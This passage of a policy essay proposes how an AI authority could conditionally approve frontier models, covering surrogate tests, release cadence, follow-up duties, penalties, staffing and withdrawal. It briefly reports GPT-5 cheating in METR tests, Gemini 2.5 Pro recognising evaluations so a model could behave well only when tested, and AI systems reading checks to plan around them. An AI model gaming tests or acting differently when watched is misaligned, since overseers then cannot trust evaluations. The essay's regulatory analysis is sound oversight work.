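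Other developers have let METR test their models on terms they helped to set. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that, in its tests of GPT-5, OpenAI's own answers to a checklist increased confidence that the results were not misleading. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later let METR test internal models for a joint report, and could approve which non-public evidence METR published. This is much better than no outside check, but it depends on the companies' goodwill.

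Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, because publishing how to speed up AI research could make AI riskier, whereas publishing a drug's trial results does not make the drug more dangerous. An AI authority would therefore have to keep more secret than the EMA does, and the public would have to trust it more, so it is more important that the authority itself sees everything. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment.

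### AI tests as surrogate endpoints

Even an authority with full access would mostly see test scores, which are surrogates for how people use a model and what it then does. A drug company must show how reliably its surrogates predict real outcomes, and few AI developers could do the same.

Research on biology shows how large the gap can be between a model's test score and how much it helps novices in a laboratory. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44% of the questions in a test of practical virology, where expert virologists averaged 22%. That summer the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual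 steps. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a considerable effect, and models have improved a great deal since.

Programming tests have overstated models' usefulness in a similar way. In 2025, METR tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use without further work. GPT-5 sometimes cheated in METR's tests, and cheating can raise a model's score without improving its ability.

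People's own impressions are even worse evidence. In another METR experiment that year, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. This shows how wrong such impressions can be, though newer tools may well save time. In October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls also measured how much faster staff thought they worked, rather than how fast the company's models were improving, which METR put at about twice the earlier rate.

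That estimate also depends partly on a surrogate, an index that combines many tests. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis found scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tests were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

In these examples, scores mostly made models look more capable than they were in practice. The opposite error is more dangerous for a safety authority. Researchers led by Joe Needham found in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could often recognise a test. Given one record from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. A model that can do this could behave well only when it is being tested for approval.

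Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to a personal blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. The company kept its risk rating at "low" but with less confidence. A low score on such a test used to be good evidence that a model could not do the work. When models score near the maximum, the authority loses that evidence but still cannot be sure that they can do the work.

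Medical researchers validate a surrogate by checking across many trials whether drugs that improve it also improve survival. AI researchers could similarly compare models' test scores before release with incidents afterwards. METR (2025) said it still needed to better understand the link between test scores and real-world abilities. Only a handful of frontier models are released each year, so such comparisons would take time, but they could work for frequent failures such as deleted files or successful scams. They could not validate a test for catastrophes, because either there would be no catastrophes to compare it with, or far too many people would already have been harmed.

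## Follow-up duties, deadlines and withdrawal for an approved AI model

The EU's deadlines for conditional approvals suit clinical trials, but if AI models followed the same timetable, most of the evidence would concern models that almost nobody still used. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues estimate that cancer medicines conditionally approved between 2017 and 2022 took a median of 4.46 years to convert to standard approval or leave the market. The last specific obligation fell due a median of 3.95 years after approval. A developer that released a new AI model every 60 days would release 27 in 4.46 years.

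### How quickly developers replace their models

The two best-known developers currently release a new model roughly every sixty days. Most of the release dates in the table come from the research group Epoch AI. The dates for autumn 2026 come from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026).

| Anthropic model | Days since the one before | OpenAI model | Days since the one before |
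|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | 73 | GPT-5.4, 5 March | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | 70 | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 42 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 57 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | 60 | GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November | About 75 |
| Average | 60 | Average | 57 |

Both companies also release other models in between. According to 新智元, the average gap between major releases by either company fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 days in 2026.

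An old model stays on sale after its successor arrives, but many customers switch long before it retires. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model (*Model deprecations*). Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports a half-life of six weeks for AI models, based on data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. If a model loses half its use every six weeks, 37% of that use remains after 60 days, 23% after 90 days and 5% after 180. Hospitals and banks probably take longer to switch than web developers, who can change models easily.

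Duties due within about six months can therefore protect many of a model's users, while later evidence mostly helps people who use its successors. The authority would also have to decide faster than the EU does. The myeloma drug selinexor had a single specific obligation, due 36 days after approval, but the EU took 1.31 years from approval to convert its conditional approval to a standard one. A developer releasing a model every 60 days would release about eight in that time.

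### Should a duty follow the model, the family or the developer?

A duty tied to a single model is easy to define, but a developer can escape it by retiring the model. If a required study was going badly, the developer could retire the model on day 179, when perhaps 5% of its use remained, and have no further duty. A drug company that did this would lose its product, but an AI developer would lose very little because the model's successor would already be on sale.

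A duty tied to a family of models, such as all versions of Claude Opus, still applies when a new version replaces an old one. But the developer chooses the family names, and two models with similar names can differ a lot. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day, but Sol scores about five points higher than Luna on Epoch AI's index of general capability. That is roughly four months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

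Duties tied to the developer are the hardest to escape. They suit matters that involve the whole company, such as security, customer vetting and incident reporting. But a developer could still avoid them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for outside control of AI companies, warns that a laboratory facing a stop could restructure or move the work abroad. The law would therefore have to transfer the duties to whoever takes over the model.

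A sensible rule would attach each duty to whatever its evidence describes. A successor model would automatically inherit every open duty and restriction, so that a developer couldn't escape them by releasing a new version. It would inherit a pass only if the developer showed that the old result still applied.

### An invented schedule

Suppose an authority conditionally approves the hypothetical flaw-finding model for vetted security teams at hospitals and banks, who must confirm every important step. The table gives an invented schedule of duties. The approval expires on day 240, which leaves the authority 60 days to decide after the last dated report.

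| | Misuse test | Incident audit | User study | Update test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the safeguards resist methods that attackers have found since release? | How often does a repair proposed by the model break a working system? | Do teams with the model repair more serious flaws? | Do the earlier results still hold? |
| Method | 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack | Random sample of 20,000 sessions from customers' records | 80 teams, half with access at once and half after five months, chosen at random | Shorter misuse test, and 5,000 repairs on copies of real systems |
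| Independent assessor | Public AI security institute | Auditor chosen by the authority | University trials unit | Public AI security institute |
| Due | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 180 | Before a major update reaches all users |
| Pass mark | At most 4 successes, and no method that works generally | At most 12 serious incidents | At least 10% more flaws repaired, and a 95% interval above zero | Failure rates at most a fifth higher than the approved version's |

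The safeguards also have to pass a misuse test before release. The test on day 60 is still necessary because attackers keep looking for new methods.

The pass marks allow for chance. Four successes in 1,000 attempts (0.4%) rule out a true rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, and twelve incidents in 20,000 sessions rule out a true rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence. Because the limits are strict, a model with a true rate of 0.4 incidents per 1,000 sessions, well within the limit, would still fail the audit about 6% of the time. A single failed audit should therefore narrow the approval but not end it.

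None of the pass marks depends on a published benchmark. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) finds that models master within months tests that researchers had expected to stay difficult for years. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators start with broad principles, because detailed rules go out of date, and make those principles more specific as they learn. The invented schedule fixes the questions and pass marks at approval but lets the assessors write new test items.

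The authority also has to define what counts as a major update. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. An update could count as major whenever the developer retrains the model, gives it a new tool or loosens a safeguard. The developer could release an urgent security fix at once and have it tested within 14 days.

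The incident audit covers harm to customers but not to people whom criminals attack with the model's help. Surveys could partly fill that gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable rise in the share of US adults facing cyber incidents since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Such polls can detect only a large wave of attacks. If 10% of 2,000 people reported an incident in each of two polls, the margin of error on the change would be about 1.9 percentage points, or some five million American adults.

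### What happens when a duty goes wrong

Suppose that the model earns its developer €1 million a day, and that the developer has deposited €40 million with the authority.

The misuse report is due on day 60 but does not arrive. The developer must stop accepting new customers, and it forfeits €1 million a day until the report arrives, unless the assessor caused the delay. Because the charge equals the model's full daily income, even a developer that expects its model to fail gains nothing by stalling. Without a report, the approval would end on day 90. The report arrives on day 78, after the developer has forfeited €18 million, and lists three successful attacks, few enough for the model to pass.

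The incident audit arrives on time but finds 31 serious incidents, above the limit of 12. In 24 of them, the model had proposed a repair to medical device software. Within a week the authority removes medical devices from the approved use and orders another audit by day 135. The new sample contains seven incidents, so the other uses stay approved. A second failed audit would have ended the approval, because the rules allow only one repeat. The CHMP set no such limit when it allowed Translarna another trial.

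On day 140, the developer applies to release a successor. The user study is still running, and its report is due in 40 days.

| From the old model | What the successor inherits |
|---|---|
| Passed misuse test | Nothing; it must pass a full test of its own before release |
| Ban on medical-device repairs | The ban, until an audit of its own supports lifting it |
| Unfinished user study | The duty, with the same due date |
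| Proof that the data centre is secure | The proof, if nothing there has changed |
| Late report | A larger deposit, because the lateness was the developer's |

The developer has to keep the old model running until the comparison ends, because the teams in the study use it until then. Otherwise the developer might retire it, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can lose access to a model during a study when it is retired. The authority could then apply the study's result to the successor if the successor did at least as well on the same set of repairs. This would resemble the EU's approach to COVID-19 vaccines adapted to new variants.

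Teams still waiting for access must not receive the successor model when it is released, or the study would lose its comparison group, as the COVID-19 vaccine trials did. A waiting list makes a randomised study acceptable only while access is limited.

### Choosing the penalties

The schedule ends an approval automatically if a duty remains unmet. The authority could instead decide each case, which would let it excuse an unlucky result or keep a model that hospitals badly need. Experience with medicines favours automatic expiry. According to *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*, conditional approvals should be reversible but in practice "barely are". Yearly expiry has not solved this, because a company avoids it by applying for renewal. Expiry would work better if it depended on the evidence, with at most one extension, granted for published reasons.

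A power to withdraw approval is also worth little if regulators don't use it, and Health Canada has rarely used its power to stop sales. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out criteria for rating control over AI, which sensibly cover records of actual intervention as well as the legal arrangements for suspending a model.

Restricting growth is a milder penalty that officials would find easier to use. A conditionally approved medicine can normally be sold to its whole approved market from the first day, so the company has less to gain from finishing the missing study. An AI developer could start with a small group of users and get more only by delivering results. Xu and colleagues recommend a similar option for medicines, letting regulators limit early access to some patients. There is some evidence from medicines that wider use works as a reward. Sutent's trial opened up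 a larger group of patients, and the company delivered it within months, although the trial was already well advanced.

Blocking the successor puts more pressure on the developer than the daily charge does. If the successor would add €5 million a day in income, an 18-day block costs the developer €90 million, five times the charge for the late report. But the successor may be safer than the model it replaces, so the authority should not block a successor that corrects the failure. The developer could also keep using the blocked model internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a suggestion that oversight of internal use could borrow from the oversight of other dangerous work, such as research on toxins and nuclear reactors.

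Fines are a familiar penalty, and the authority can match them to the offence. For medicines, though, the largest EU fine may only offset what a company expects to gain from a year's delay. A developer can also contest a fine for longer than its model stays on sale. Fines are most useful against concealment, such as hiding an incident from the auditor, where the authority needs time to prove what happened.

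With a deposit, the authority already holds the money, and the developer has to argue to get it back. The €40 million covers both 30 days of lateness and €10 million to finish the studies if the developer abandons them. A deposit would have been useful when the trial promised for Diacomit fell through. A small developer may not have the cash, however, so the amount should depend on the model's income.

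The last safeguard is to have outside researchers run the studies at the developer's expense. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that drug companies might delay reporting bad results to postpone a withdrawal. An AI developer would have the same temptation, and it holds nearly all the records of how people use its model. If it also chose the researchers, they would have a reason to please it, so the authority should choose them and pay them with the developer's money. Outside researchers will understand the model less well at first, but a shared technical team at the authority can help them. They will also learn commercial secrets, which strict confidentiality rules can protect.

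The best combination is probably an approval that expires if the developer doesn't meet its follow-up duties, limits on growth, and a deposit. All three take effect without a new investigation, which matters when a developer releases a model's successor after two months.

### How many people the authority would need

The authority would need more staff who can run tests themselves than a drug regulator does, because the EMA assesses studies that companies have already done. In 2025 the EMA had about 900 staff and could call on thousands of experts from national agencies. The EU AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, had about 125 staff, and only some of them worked on frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of roughly £66 million a year, but no power to refuse a release.

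新智元 counted 14 major releases by Anthropic and OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September 2026, or about 19 a year. The estimate below allows for a few more from other developers. The staff numbers are rough assumptions.

| Work | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing applications and follow-up reports | 25 models a year, two years of one person's work on each | 50 |
| Inspecting developers | Six developers, five inspectors for each | 30 |
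| Designing and renewing tests | One shared team | 40 |
| Law, security and administration | | 30 |
| Total | | 150 |

That is somewhat more than the EU AI Office had in 2025, and about a sixth of the EMA's staff. If major updates raised the number of assessments from 25 a year to 100, and each took as much work, the total would reach 300 staff. They would also be hard to recruit, because AI developers compete for the same specialists and pay them very well.

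The public testers could belong to the authority or remain separate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which examines the UK's options, suggests keeping the AI Security Institute as a source of expertise for an independent regulator. This separation would also reduce the conflict of interest seen in PRIME, where the same people may advise a company and later judge its product.

Assessors would need several kinds of access:

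- They need the exact version that customers use. OpenAI believed that some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 Astra had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge, so even careful testers can end up judging a slightly different product.
- They need a version without safeguards, to see what a thief could do with it.
- They need customers' records with the names removed, and internal reports of incidents.
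- They need ordinary customer accounts for some of the tests. *Who Can Say No?* warns that an AI system may be able to read a check and plan around it, and unannounced tests make this harder.

### Switching off a model that people depend on

A hosted model, which runs only on computers that the developer controls, is much easier to withdraw than a medicine. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US export control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Lartruvo, the quickest full withdrawal among the medicines discussed earlier, took six months.

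The speed was impressive, but the procedure was a poor model for an AI authority, at least by Anthropic's account. The letter contained no detailed explanation of the danger. Officials gave only spoken evidence that users could bypass a safeguard in one narrow way, and Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws without bypassing a safeguard. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. With a published pass mark, both sides would at least have known in advance what counted as a failure.

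The government lifted the order after almost three weeks. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments. The result looks much like a conditional approval, but none of the commitments, as reported, has a due date or a pass mark, so nobody can say when Anthropic will have fulfilled them.

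A fast withdrawal can hurt customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that businesses may have built such a model into internal tools and autonomous agents. A hospital that suddenly loses the model it uses to find security flaws could become easier to attack. The authority could follow the EMA's practice with doubtful drugs and stop new users first, while giving existing users a short period to switch. It could also require the developer to keep the previous approved model available for, say, 90 days after each replacement.

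Sometimes it would be enough to withdraw approval for one use of a model. Anthropic designed Fable 5 so that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers questions on some risky topics. If a model failed to meet a duty for one use, the authority could order a similar switch to a less capable model for that use alone.

Publishing a model's weights removes all these options. Even an ordinary recall can be hard. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve shipments of the poisonous medicine of 1937. Published weights are harder to recall than those bottles because anyone can copy them. The developer can still study incidents and warn users, but the authority can no longer withdraw the model and has leverage only over the developer's next release.

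### Rivals outside the authority's reach

An authority can set conditions for a foreign developer that wants to sell in its market, as the EMA does for American drug companies, but it cannot stop a criminal from downloading a model published abroad. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

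Withdrawing the flaw-finding model might therefore keep similar abilities from criminals for about half a year. The delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems, but this will be harder if they lose the model too. The authority should normally cut off general users first and vetted defenders last, unless the problem arose from the defenders' own use.

Private pressure could reach some developers that the law does not cover. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers should require outside supervision as a condition of money, insurance and computing power. But it accepts that contracts will bind only willing companies, and that the most powerful systems will eventually need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions set out in law.

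If a model comes from a foreign supplier, that supplier's government could disable it in an evening, even if a European authority had written careful rules for gradual withdrawal. After the Fable 5 order, some European lawmakers described the US government's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch". The European authority could reduce the damage by requiring hospitals to test a replacement from another supplier in advance.

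### Can follow-up be enough when the harm is irreversible?

A report on day 60 cannot reverse the deaths from an epidemic that a model helped somebody start. This suggests that, for irreversible harms, no follow-up duty can replace proof before release. Some proposals would require the proof even earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have developers notify the government before large training runs. As the risks grew, developers might also have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually wait for permission, as companies do before a rocket launch. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a form of approval that requires developers to argue for a model's safety before they start developing it.

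Tests before release can also be wrong, and follow-up limits how long people stay exposed to the mistake. Suppose a hosted model creates a 1% chance of a disaster in its first year, spread evenly over the year. If the misuse test on day 60 reveals the danger and the authority switches the model off that day, the chance falls to about 0.16%. If the test has only a 50% chance of revealing the danger, the overall chance of a disaster is about 0.58%. Refusing a release may also lead to permanent harm from attacks that a defensive model could have prevented.

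This argument supports follow-up duties, but only weakly supports relaxing the entry test. The calculation assumes that the danger is spread evenly over time, but attackers may rush to use a new model before its developer repairs the safeguards. It also assumes that the test can find the danger before anyone exploits it. For a harm that could kill many people at once, the developer should therefore still have to meet the separate limit on risk to outsiders before release, and the later tests should check whether the model was rightly judged to meet it. The argument fails altogether if the weights are published, because the chance of a disaster then stays at 1% whatever the test on day 60 finds.
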